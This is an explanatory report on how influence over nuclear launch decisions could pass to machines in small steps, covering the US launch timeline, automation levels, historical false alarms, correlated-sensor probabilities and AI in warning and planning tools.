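# How Control over Nuclear Decisions Can Pass to Machines in Small Steps

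## How a decision to use nuclear weapons is prepared, made and carried out

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. No adviser has to agree, and neither the armed forces nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). This legal or doctrinal right to make a decision is formal authority. Effective influence is the degree to which a person's own judgement can change the outcome. A leader can keep full formal authority while losing much of their effective influence.

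In a hypothetical case, a president signs a launch order after a few minutes' thought. Software has sorted the sensor reports and labelled them an attack. It has also compared possible responses, displayed two with the preferred one on top, and calculated when the order must go out to launch the land-based missiles before they are destroyed. The president may refuse, wait or demand another plan. But any fact that might prompt a refusal would have to come through the same system, and a new plan would take longer than the time left. The order is lawful, but it is hard to say how much of the decision is the president's own.

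The case is invented, but such an arrangement could come about without anyone proposing it, because each piece could be added separately, as an improvement to a warning display or a planning tool. In this process, called incremental delegation, influence over a decision passes to machines through many small steps, none of which is itself a decision to hand over control. Where those steps could occur depends on how states detect attacks, prepare options and send orders.

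### The five functions

Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of authority over nuclear weapons, including warning, planning, deciding and directing forces. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, facilities and equipment that leaders use to exercise that authority. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general who once directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, calls NC2 the ways and NC3 the means. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites estimates of more than 200 across the armed forces. Most of them also serve conventional operations.

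US doctrine, as Shanahan describes it, divides NC2 into five functions. Force management is the assignment, training, deployment, maintenance and supply of nuclear forces. Planning is writing and revising plans for their use. Situation monitoring is collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces, possible targets, emerging nuclear powers and world events. Decision-making is the assessment, review and consultation that go into a decision about using the weapons. Force direction is carrying out that decision, which includes launching weapons, ending an attack or disabling weapons.

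Only one of the five concerns deciding, and even its definition describes preparing a choice more than making one. Official lists also vary. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) takes its list from the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review: detecting and characterising an attack, adaptive planning, conferences with the president, receiving and executing orders, and managing and directing forces. This list covers much the same activities but describes them in terms of the equipment.

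### Half an hour under attack

The hardest case for this process is a large attack by land-based missiles from Russia, which would take about thirty minutes to arrive. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) reconstructs that half hour step by step, counting the minutes from the Russian launch. Bruce Blair was a missile launch officer and later co-founded Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons.

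| Minute | What happens | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects a missile's hot plume and transmits the data at once | Machines |
| 4 | Early-warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America | Duty officers |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and dial in the advisers they can reach | Duty officers |
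| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, describes the threat, the options and their consequences, and recommends one | One commander |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; computers update the predicted impact areas | Machines and warning teams |
| 10–17 | The president hears updates and deliberates | The president |
| 17–17.5 | The president names an option and proves his or her identity with a code | The president and Pentagon staff |
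| 18–20 | The Pentagon war room formats and transmits the launch order | Pentagon staff |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order, target and unlock the missiles, and send launch signals | Missile crews |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos in a pre-programmed sequence | Machines |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode | |

The president has about eight minutes, one for the briefing and up to seven to decide. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* gives similar figures of perhaps less than a minute for the briefing and fewer than ten minutes to decide. Other people on the call may have less influence than their rank suggests. According to Blair, the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the rest only listen unless the president asks for their views, and in exercises and real alerts some have failed to join the call in time. The options come from a book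 of prepared war plans, which a military aide carries in the briefcase known as the football. A president can ask Strategic Command for an alternative if time permits, but seven minutes is hardly enough.

*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) describes a safeguard against false alarms in which a warning counts as a viable threat only when two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, confirm it. But on Blair's schedule, the president hears the options before the ground radars have reported anything.

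Much of the operational detail is secret, so this timeline is an informed reconstruction, and it applies to only one kind of attack. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* gives a flight time of 15 minutes for missiles from forward-deployed submarines. In that case, Blair's launch order, which goes out at minute 18 at the earliest, would come after the first explosions. Brown, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, instead subtracted the time needed for launch procedures, two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine missiles, which leaves at most 18 to 28 minutes for everything else.

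Chambers and colleagues object to describing the process as a straight line from warning to launch, as they say an earlier account by Blair does. The Institute for Defense Analyses carried out their study for the Pentagon at the request of Congress, drawing on 33 interviews with specialists. In their version, officials move back and forth between assessing the situation and working out responses, and a nuclear strike is one possible outcome, with no presumption in its favour. This is a fair correction for most crises, but it changes less for the case in the table, because Chambers and colleagues also expect a president with only minutes to decide to draw on preplanned options.

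### Launch on warning

The deadline comes from the land-based missiles, because their silos can't move and an attacker knows where they are. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and bombers can move. Launch on warning means launching based on sensor reports of an incoming attack, before any warhead has exploded. It lets a president use the silo missiles before they are destroyed.

Writers disagree about what the related terms mean. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, uses "launch under attack" to mean firing after the enemy has launched but before impact. Hays uses it to mean waiting until the first detonations on American or allied territory, and uses "ride out" to mean waiting until the first strike is over. The difference matters greatly to the president, who knows after a detonation that an attack is real, but before one has only sensor data and other people's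 interpretation of it.

Chambers and colleagues report that American governments of both parties have kept the option of launching on warning while holding to a policy of not relying on it. They think a president would feel strong pressure to use it only if a massive strike looked likely to destroy the American forces, which they consider extremely unlikely. They would still keep the option, because an attacker has less reason to strike if the missiles might leave their silos first. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* argues instead that deterrence no longer needs a quick launch, because most US weapons are on submarines that such a strike cannot reach. The disagreement is over how much the silo missiles add to the deterrence the submarines already provide. Either way, while the option exists, even a president who does not want to use it has only minutes to decide, because waiting too long amounts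 to deciding against it.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* describes a proposal called "decide under attack", in which a president who learns of an attack chooses to retaliate but orders the forces to wait until a specified later time.

### A crisis that lasts days

Most crises would unfold more slowly than Blair's timeline. Chambers and colleagues judge that the most likely extreme situation in which the United States might consider prompt nuclear use is a regional war in which an adversary has already exploded a nuclear weapon. Pressure to respond would then build over hours or a few days, with no fixed deadline. It would come from fear of another strike, battlefield losses and weakening support from allies. Shanahan allows that deliberations could last weeks.

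More time changes nearly every part of the process. Intelligence reports and accounts from commanders in the field add to the satellite and radar data. Strategic Command and the regional commands can adapt a plan to the president's guidance instead of using a prepared one unchanged. The usual forum is the National Security Council, where the departments debate policy, rather than an emergency conference call. The president can also ask for a better option than those presented.

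All this gives leaders more room to use their own judgement, but it also gives them more prepared material to rely on. Software may have selected or arranged the evidence in any intelligence summary or damage estimate, and the people reading it may have little practice with nuclear questions. Chambers and colleagues found that most of the people likely to take part in these deliberations have had minimal exposure to the process, and that the regional commands are less ready to plan operations involving nuclear weapons. A president with three days can question an assessment in ways that seven minutes would not allow, but it is uncertain whether anyone in the room will know which questions to ask.

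### Command in Russia, China and India

Other states arrange the work differently, and less is publicly known about how they do it. Saltini and colleagues group Russia with the United States because both run vast systems from the Cold War, with hundreds of ground, space and airborne nodes, under a single decision-maker. The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a system for retaliating even if an attack had killed the leadership. China has a much simpler system and little old hardware to work around, so it can bring in new technology faster. India puts the decision under the collective oversight of a Nuclear Command Authority, which consists of a Political Council chaired by the prime minister and an Executive Council that supports it. India's command centres are close to the capital, which allows tight control with less infrastructure but raises the worry that one failure could disable much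 of the system.

These differences affect where people could lose influence over the decision. A council can in principle catch an error that one person would miss, but having several members protects less than it seems to if they all look at the same machine-made assessment.

### Four stages and ten levels

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. They also warned that automation changes people's work rather than merely replacing it.

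They described the degree of automation with a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank had drawn up in 1978 for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The levels are as follows.

1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows the alternatives to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
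6. It gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts, and then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it.
10. It selects and acts with no regard to the person.

The scale's wording fits the last two stages best, but the idea also applies to the others, so nuclear tasks can be roughly placed by both stage and level. Acquiring information is already near the top of the scale, since a satellite detects a plume and transmits the data without human approval. Analysis is around the middle, because computers predict where the missiles will land, while trained officers interpret the warning and state their confidence in it. The machine's part in selection looks small in the American system, perhaps level 1 or 2, because people wrote the plans and a commander makes the recommendation.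 Action is close to level 5, since a missile launches through a pre-programmed sequence, but only after a crew has authenticated an order and sent the launch signal.

On this reading, much could change while the president's rights stayed the same. If a planning tool cut twelve options to three, and later marked one of them as best, selection would move from level 2 to level 4. Nobody would have delegated the decision, and the launch crews would do what they do now.

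People usually use simpler terms for these levels. A human in the loop must approve each action, while a human on the loop supervises and may intervene. Approval corresponds to level 5 and a right of veto to level 6, and Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role*, found that researchers overwhelmingly recommend these two levels. Their review, by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has not been peer reviewed, and because it is about power plants, it applies to weapons only by analogy. It also defines level 6 more loosely than the original scale does, as a machine that acts, informs the operator and then leaves a set time to intervene. That may be good enough in a control room. Commanders can recall a bomber, as Hays points out, but they cannot disable an intercontinental missile after launch, so a right to intervene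 at that point would be useless.

The same review found near-agreement that machines should take on lower-level tasks, such as perceiving and identifying things, and that people should keep the decisions, especially where the risks are high. In nuclear command, this would leave the choice with a person but let machines establish what that person is deciding about. General Anthony Cotton seems to have seen the difficulty. In a statement quoted by Hays, he promised the Senate in March 2025, as head of Strategic Command, that a human would be in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. "Informing" extends the promise to the first two stages, but it is less clear what approval would mean there, as nobody signs off each reading from a satellite.

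### Rules, learned patterns and language models

How much a person can check also depends on the kind of software. Rule-based automation follows instructions that people wrote. For example, a program might raise an alert only when both infrared and radar data show a missile. Such a program can fail because of a bad rule or a broken part, but an engineer can read the rule and find the fault.

Machine learning works from examples. Developers might give a program many labelled images and adjust it until its answers match the labels. The resulting rule is a large set of numbers that nobody wrote and few people can interpret. Shanahan mentions the computer vision models of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. Such models can do better than written rules when the patterns are too complicated to spell out. They are less reliable on cases unlike their examples, and there are no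 real examples of a large nuclear attack.

Large language models are machine-learning systems trained on enormous quantities of text. They can summarise reports, answer questions and draft courses of action in fluent prose. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that they were too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis in support of nuclear decisions. Stronger models have appeared since, but greater skill does not by itself make it easier to trace a summary to its evidence.

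Any of the three can serve as decision support, which is software that gives a human decision-maker assessments, forecasts or suggested courses of action. Chambers and colleagues report that the Pentagon was already developing such a tool for the president and senior advisers in 2019, but do not describe its methods. Accounts differ on how far newer AI has entered the system. Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. Saltini and colleagues, writing two months earlier, thought it highly likely that integration had begun. They cite Cotton's plans and work by OpenAI and Anthropic with American nuclear weapons laboratories, but laboratory research is weak evidence that AI is used in warning centres, so their conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports. Shanahan's position is also hard to reconcile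 with Cotton's plans, since he quotes the general as saying that Strategic Command will use AI to "enable and accelerate" decision-making.

They disagree less about the systems around nuclear command. Shanahan thinks AI will almost certainly enter these systems, because intelligence staffs and conventional forces have their own reasons to adopt it. For example, an analyst might use a language model to summarize reports on an adversary's troop movements for a purpose unrelated to nuclear weapons. The summary could then go into a broader assessment, and from there into a president's briefing, with no note of where it came from.

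## How machine analysis shapes the warning leaders receive

A warning of nuclear attack goes through six steps before a president hears it as a few spoken sentences. Sensors pick up signals, software filters them, computers combine the results from several sensors, programs and officers classify what remains, commanders say how confident they are, and someone briefs the president. Every step makes the information easier to use by leaving some of it out. A person near the end can therefore correct a mistake only by going back to the discarded information or finding other evidence.

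### From sensor to briefing

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) is one of the fullest public accounts of how American missile warnings travel from satellites to command posts, though it is more than forty years old. Hart and Goldwater wrote it for the Senate Armed Services Committee after two false alarms in June 1980.

Warning of a missile attack begins with infrared satellites and ground radars. A satellite can detect a launch but cannot determine why the missile was launched or what it carries, and radar cannot check the satellite's reading until the missile rises into view minutes later.

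Software then compares each heat source with the signatures of earlier Soviet launches. Other events in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar in infrared, so the designers have to choose between missing a missile and swamping the officers with irrelevant readings. An officer can investigate a harmless reading that the software lets through, but a real launch that it rejects never appears on the screen, so only another sensor would reveal the mistake.

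In 1980, many doubtful readings reached duty officers at four command posts, who discussed them by conference call. If a threat seemed possible, the officers called a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Between January 1979 and June 1980 they held 3,703 routine calls, 147 calls about possible threats to North America, and four threat assessment conferences. Nobody had ever convened the final stage, a missile attack conference, which includes the president. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, lists a fifth threat assessment conference because it includes a repeat of the June 1980 fault.

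The next step is fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one picture. Most of the radars sent data only to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian command in Colorado, which analysed it and passed on the results. But the satellites and the newest coastal radars also sent their data directly to the other three command posts, so officers there could compare two separate calculations of any submarine missile attack.

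When data from several sources is combined into a single picture, disagreements between the sources are hidden unless someone designs the picture to show them. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes Pathfinder, a newer NORAD tool that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. That data used to be held in separate systems, so no one at NORAD could see it all together. Pathfinder is an improvement, but an officer who doubts the combined picture still needs access to the separate feeds.

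Classification can go wrong even when every sensor works. In October 1979 a radar tracked an old rocket body falling out of orbit, and the system generated a report of a missile launch and impact. In March 1980 Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. Computers project a "fan" of places where a missile might land, and the fan for one of the four missiles included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. William Odom, a military assistant at the White House, reported the episode to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), Odom noted that launches from that site were not unusual. Such background knowledge helps people judge a reading that resembles a threat.

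NORAD also tells leaders how confident it is in a warning, but a word like "high" leaves out the reasons. "High" could mean that the signal looks very much like a missile or that an attack has very probably begun, so the person who hears it has to ask the officers who chose the word which they meant.

Very little of the original evidence may be left by the time a leader is briefed. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call President Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Brzezinski had only what Odom told him by telephone. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this to 9 November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it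 to 3 June 1980. Gates was retelling Brzezinski's account, so the exact numbers and timings deserve some caution.

### Four false alarms

Human judgement stopped each of the best-known false alarms, but the people involved had very different evidence to work with.

| Alarm | What the equipment showed | What people could compare it with | How they recognised the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, Greenland, October 1960 | A missile attack, caused by radar echoes from the moon | By a much-repeated account, the knowledge that the Soviet leader was in New York | Officers quickly judged an attack implausible |
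| NORAD, 9 November 1979 | About 1,400 Soviet missiles | Direct feeds from the sensors | The sensors did not confirm the attack |
| NORAD, 3 and 6 June 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles | Direct feeds, and the displays at other command posts | The sensors showed nothing, and the numbers made no sense |
| Soviet Union, September 1983 | Five American missiles, at the "highest" confidence | Very little in the time available | The duty officer doubted the alarm and reported a malfunction |

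In November 1979, test data that simulated a Soviet attack got into the live warning computers. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the simulation was part of a software test and nobody could explain how it reached the live displays. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

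According to a declassified memorandum published by the National Security Archive, the direct sensor feeds exposed the error. Within sixty seconds, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed anomalies that a real mass attack would not have produced. Settling the matter took longer: six minutes according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, while another National Security Archive posting gives eight for NORAD to reach its conclusion. Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane had taken off, without the president aboard.

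The June 1980 fault occurred after the analysis stage, in the messages NORAD sent to other command posts. NORAD constantly tested the lines with messages in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. At 2:26 in the morning of 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Its officers telephoned NORAD, where nobody could see any launches. They also ordered bomber crews to start their engines, and later to shut them down but stay aboard.

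Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognised the error within minutes because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were not all seeing the same thing. But NORAD's officers had no display of their own outgoing messages, so they could not see what the other command posts were seeing.

The senators concluded that the "total system worked properly" because people had caught the machine's mistake. In 1985, however, GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators' conclusion is fair about the outcome, but they also doubted whether the officers, who remained confused after identifying the error, could have recognised a real attack that followed a burst of false data. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan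 argues that officials might have reacted more dangerously if the alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis.

The 1983 alarm was different because the fault lay in the satellite warning system. People usually attribute it to sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a siren, a red screen flashing "launch", and no clean sensor feed that could show the mistake. The system reported five missiles, an unlikely way to start a nuclear war because almost all the Soviet forces would have survived to retaliate. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) recount in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that Petrov had a "funny feeling", put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, and reported a malfunction.

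Petrov's report kept a false warning from reaching the Soviet leadership. The report was partly a guess, and another officer with the same display could have guessed the other way. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) credits Petrov's doubts with stopping a Soviet launch. This overstates his role, because his job was to alert the leaders, who would still have had to decide whether to launch.

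### How much one alarm proves

Petrov's estimate may have been far too high, even for a very good warning system. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and a sensor detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on 0.1% of the days without one, or about once every three years. These figures are invented, but they show how an accurate sensor can be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm.

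In a billion such days there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also give about a million false alarms, so only about 0.1% of its alarms would be real. The false alarms outnumber the real ones because peaceful days are so much more common than days with an attack.

If a second sensor's errors were unrelated to the first's, it would confirm 980 of the 990 detected attacks but only about 1,000 of the million false alarms. If the same software processed both feeds, and half the false alarms in one also appeared in the other, the second sensor would confirm about 500,000 false alarms.

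| Evidence | Real attacks, per billion days | False alarms, per billion days | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm from one sensor | 990 | About 1,000,000 | About 0.1% |
| Alarms from two independent sensors | 980 | About 1,000 | About 49% |
| Alarms from two sensors with shared software | 980 | About 500,000 | About 0.2% |

The chance that a double alarm is real is *pd*² / (*pd*² + (1 − *p*)*fr*), where *p* is the prior chance of attack, *d* the detection rate, *f* the false alarm rate, and *r* the chance that the second sensor repeats a false alarm from the first. With independent sensors, *r* equals *f*, or 0.001. With the shared software, it is 0.5. Even a weak link between the sensors makes a double alarm much less reliable. If the second sensor repeats just one false alarm in a hundred, the chance that a double alarm is real falls from 49% to about 9%.

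The two kinds of double alarm look the same to an officer because both show two systems in agreement. Only someone who knows how the systems work can tell how strongly that agreement supports the warning. In June 1980, the random fault put different numbers on different screens, which was a clue that the warning was false. If a fault had sent the same false number to every command post, that clue would have been missing and the warning would have looked better confirmed.

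This is why the American system pairs infrared satellites with radar. Whatever causes a false radar echo is unlikely to produce a hot plume as well. But this protection depends on keeping the rest of the chain separate too. If one program interprets both signals, a mistake in that program can distort both readings. Hart and Goldwater applied similar reasoning to people, and recommended that the officers who judge whether an attack is under way not be responsible for responding to it.

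### What leaders already believe

The result also depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm. In a severe crisis, someone might put that chance at one in a thousand, and a single alarm from the same sensor would then raise it to about 50%. So an intelligence assessment that makes an attack seem a thousand times more likely has about the same effect as an alarm from a second, independent sensor. If the assessment is wrong, the sensor's false alarms will be much more dangerous even though the sensor works exactly as before.

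The Soviet Union had such an assessment programme in the early 1980s. The KGB's operation RYAN, named from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, collected signs that the West was preparing to strike first. A speech published by the National Security Archive (2018) shows that Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, made this work the KGB's "main objective" from 1981 and told his officers not to miss an enemy's preparations. An officer with those instructions has good reason to report even a doubtful sign.

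The KGB also used a computer model that weighed military, economic and political data to estimate how the Soviet Union compared with the United States. The result could look like an independent, objective measurement, but it depended on what officers had collected and which factors the designers thought important. If the designers already feared that their country was falling dangerously behind, that fear could shape the calculation that leaders received.

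It is hard to say how much the model itself added to Soviet fears. Documents in the National Security Archive's collection show that senior Soviet figures feared a Western first strike in 1983 to varying degrees, and they had reasons besides the model, including NATO exercises. According to The World, a declassified US report also found that Soviet leaders had come to believe the United States might be seeking the superiority needed for such a strike. RYAN is therefore better evidence that analysis can reinforce a fear than that a computer created one. Petrov's alarm came during this period, when leaders would have been unusually ready to believe it.

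### AI in warning and intelligence today

Some AI is already part of nuclear early warning, if the term includes rule-based programs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a February 2025 workshop of 30 people from government, research institutes and elsewhere. Participants broadly agreed that parts of the American system used AI, mainly for early warning and signals processing. According to the summary, "classic AI", which follows written rules, combines data from several command centres for tactical warning. The United States is probably exploring machine learning as well, but it is unclear whether it is considering generative AI, which produces text, images and other media.

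Mishra and Reiner describe a similar arrangement, in which rule-based programs identify a missile's launch and trajectory from sensor data, then pass the result to human operators for validation. Experts disagree about whether AI has entered nuclear command partly because they disagree about whether such programs count as AI. If any automated reasoning counts, AI arrived decades ago, but there is much less evidence that modern learned models are in use. Because the workshop was unclassified, it can't establish what the secret systems contain.

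Missile warning seems likely to use more machine learning. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that in 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The program uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. In 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

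Forecasting tools go further and are meant to predict what an adversary will do. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the company Rhombus has a $200 million US Air Force contract for an AI platform to support strategic decisions. One of its products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78%, were accurate. That rate is weak evidence of how well the product would warn of a nuclear attack, because a tool can do well on thousands of everyday predictions and still give mostly false alarms about an event that rare.

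Workshop participants counted early warning and maintenance among the "low-stakes" uses of AI. They also worried less about AI when people had time to check its output than when it supported a rapid decision. These two judgements are hard to reconcile, because in a launch-on-warning crisis early warning supports the most rapid decision of all, and a mistake there affects every later step. The participants knew of no agreed method for judging proposals to add more AI.

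### Influence from outside the warning system

Shanahan thinks that even careful control of AI in the nuclear system would leave a gap, because the intelligence and conventional systems around it use AI. He worries that leaders may not know AI has shaped what they are reading. They would then have no particular reason to question it, and in a crisis they might have no time to find out.

Suppose an image-recognition program mistakes a line of trucks near an airbase for mobile missile launchers, and an analyst's database records the label. A language model uses the database to write a summary that mentions increased launcher activity. A forecasting tool then uses the database and the summary to raise its estimate of the likelihood of an attack. An official prepares a briefing that cites the imagery, the summary and the forecast. The leader appears to have three pieces of evidence, but all of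 them depend on the same misread photograph.

This is the shared-software problem from the sensor example, except that no engineer is responsible for the whole chain. Shanahan calls such effects cascading because a small error in one system can have disproportionate consequences once many models are connected. An adversary could also start the process deliberately, for instance with a fake recording of a leader or a disinformation campaign meant to distort warning indicators. The Federation of American Scientists adds that AI may "blend by default" into core nuclear systems as more computing comes to depend on it for basic functions.

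Analysts repeated each other's errors long before AI, and Shanahan concedes that some of AI's effects may not be very different from what happened before. But AI could increase the scale of the problem, because many offices using the same model may make the same mistake at the same time. Fluent summaries can also make it harder to see that several reports come from the same source.

There is no known case in which AI in a conventional or intelligence system led to a mistaken nuclear judgement, so the risk remains hypothetical. The closest example in the recent literature is from conventional war. Agahi cites the February 2026 strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning about relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. The comparison is indirect, because commanders in that war were choosing targets, not judging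 whether a nuclear attack had begun, but it shows why checking the original evidence matters.

Shanahan wants leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. He also calls for studies of how AI in neighbouring systems could influence nuclear decisions, covering both the most likely routes and the most dangerous ones, because no current simulation can capture the whole system in a crisis. Disclosure is a sensible start, but a label alone would be useless if AI contributed to nearly every report. A leader would learn more from a record that traces each important claim to the photograph, intercept or sensor reading it came from.

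### Does better analysis catch errors and buy time?

Many specialists see AI as a way to reduce these dangers. Agahi suggests that it could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles and detect unusual readings that point to a broken sensor. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer. They argue that, used properly, it could reduce accidents in nuclear operations and give leaders more time. Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning and the tracking of an adversary's forces.

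Past false alarms suggest how much this would help. A better classifier might well have recognised the moon in 1960 or the falling rocket body in 1979. It might also have recognised the reflections in 1983, if its developers had included similar cases. The November 1979 alarm would have been harder to catch, because the false data came from a simulation of an attack. A program that compared the data with known attack patterns could easily have made the warning look more credible. In June 1980 the sensors and the analysis were working, so improving either would have made no difference.

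The remedies for the NORAD failures were much simpler, and none of them needed AI. As Hart and Goldwater and GAO describe, engineers changed the format of the line-test message, added a check that outgoing messages matched the original data, and gave NORAD a display of what it was sending. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. The Air Force built a separate $16 million test facility to keep simulated attacks away from the live system. These changes gave people a better view of the evidence or kept a fault from spreading.

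Suppose, again using invented figures, that machine learning cuts each sensor's false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% without missing any more attacks. With two independent sensors, the chance that a double alarm is real rises from 49% to about 99%. But if the sensors share the software and repeat half of each other's false alarms, the chance rises only from 0.2% to about 2%. A double alarm is therefore far more likely to be real if it comes from two ordinary sensors that fail independently than from two improved ones that repeat each other's false alarms.

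These figures also leave out the skill that officers can lose when a filter removes false tracks. Officers in 1980 were used to harmless readings because they dealt with them every day. If software removes nearly all of these readings, officers will have more time for the remaining cases but less practice at recognising a mistake. The workshop participants also worried about this loss of skill. Horowitz and colleagues note that experiments on automation bias also suggest people check a machine less once they trust it.

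The claim that machine analysis gives leaders more time is weaker when missiles are already in flight. On Blair's timeline, instant analysis would save only the roughly three minutes between the satellite's detection and the warning teams' report, and people use those minutes to look for errors. In 1979, officers noticed within a minute that something was wrong, but they needed several more minutes to be sure. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the supposed gain in decision time has not been tested against alternatives, such as changes in doctrine. Some participants thought AI could reduce the time available, because faster analysis encourages faster decisions.

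AI is more useful in a crisis that lasts for days, when analysts can use it to find evidence they would otherwise miss and then check what it finds. According to The New Republic, Rhombus officials said that during a confrontation between India and Pakistan, their system identified activity at Pakistani bases that someone could have mistaken for nuclear escalation, and showed that it was not. The company's account of its own product is weak evidence, but it is a plausible example of better analysis calming a crisis, as long as the people who receive a reassuring assessment check it as carefully as they would an alarming one.

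## How machine recommendations shape the options leaders see

When leaders believe that an attack has begun, or that a war is going badly, they usually receive their options as a short list. Each option, such as a strike on an enemy's missile bases, combines hundreds of smaller choices about targets, weapons and timing that planners have already made. A president can reject the whole list, but can compare only the options on it.

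### Menus before software

American nuclear planning starts with written guidance from the president on what nuclear forces should be able to do. The Pentagon turns this into more detailed instructions. Strategic Command then chooses targets, assigns weapons to them, works out timings, estimates the damage, and groups the attacks into options that a president can order quickly. At the October 2025 hearing on Admiral Richard Correll's nomination to lead the command, a senator described part of the job as giving the president "a broad array of options" (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2025). The senator was worried that an adversary might use a small nuclear weapon if it believed the United States had no suitable reply.

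In written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Correll listed what he would probably consider before recommending an option: the president's objectives, the posture of the forces, the consequences of using them or not, and the effects on the vital interests of the United States and its allies. He said it was difficult to be more precise because the circumstances would determine which factors mattered. A commander can wait until a crisis to decide how much each factor counts, but for a program that ranks options, someone has to set those weights in advance, either explicitly or through the examples used to train it.

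Prepared attack plans limited presidents' choices long before anyone thought of using AI. The first Single Integrated Operational Plan, which combined the attack plans for American bombers, land-based missiles and submarines, came into force in 1961. Planners built it around one enormous attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies, and made it hard to leave China out even if China had taken no part in the war. Later versions offered more choices, but the smaller attacks were still huge, and in 1974 President Nixon signed a directive ordering planners to prepare more limited ones. Despite his formal authority, the president could in practice order only what planners had prepared, unless he had time to wait for another plan.

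Software adds to an old problem because there may be no one who can explain why it produced the options it did. The people who wrote the Cold War plans knew why they had grouped the targets as they did, and a president with enough time could have asked them.

### Generating, scoring and leaving out

A planning program can do several jobs that staff officers do now. It can generate options by matching weapons to targets, score each option against the president's aims, rank the results, and drop the ones that score badly. It can also predict how the enemy would respond. Language models may be involved even earlier. Shanahan mentions their use for "problem scoping", or working out what question a plan has to answer.

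Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control at the National Security Council, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that a program might flag certain targets as mattering little for the president's political objective, or as already destroyed by other weapons. He doubts that people could keep track of all this during a general nuclear war, while the president is making decisions minute by minute.

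He also describes how such tools could reduce the number of nuclear weapons in a plan. If planners are unsure where a mobile missile launcher is, they may need two or three warheads to be confident of destroying it. With better information, or a conventional weapon already waiting nearby, they might not need a nuclear weapon. A president would then have a less destructive option that planners could not have offered before.

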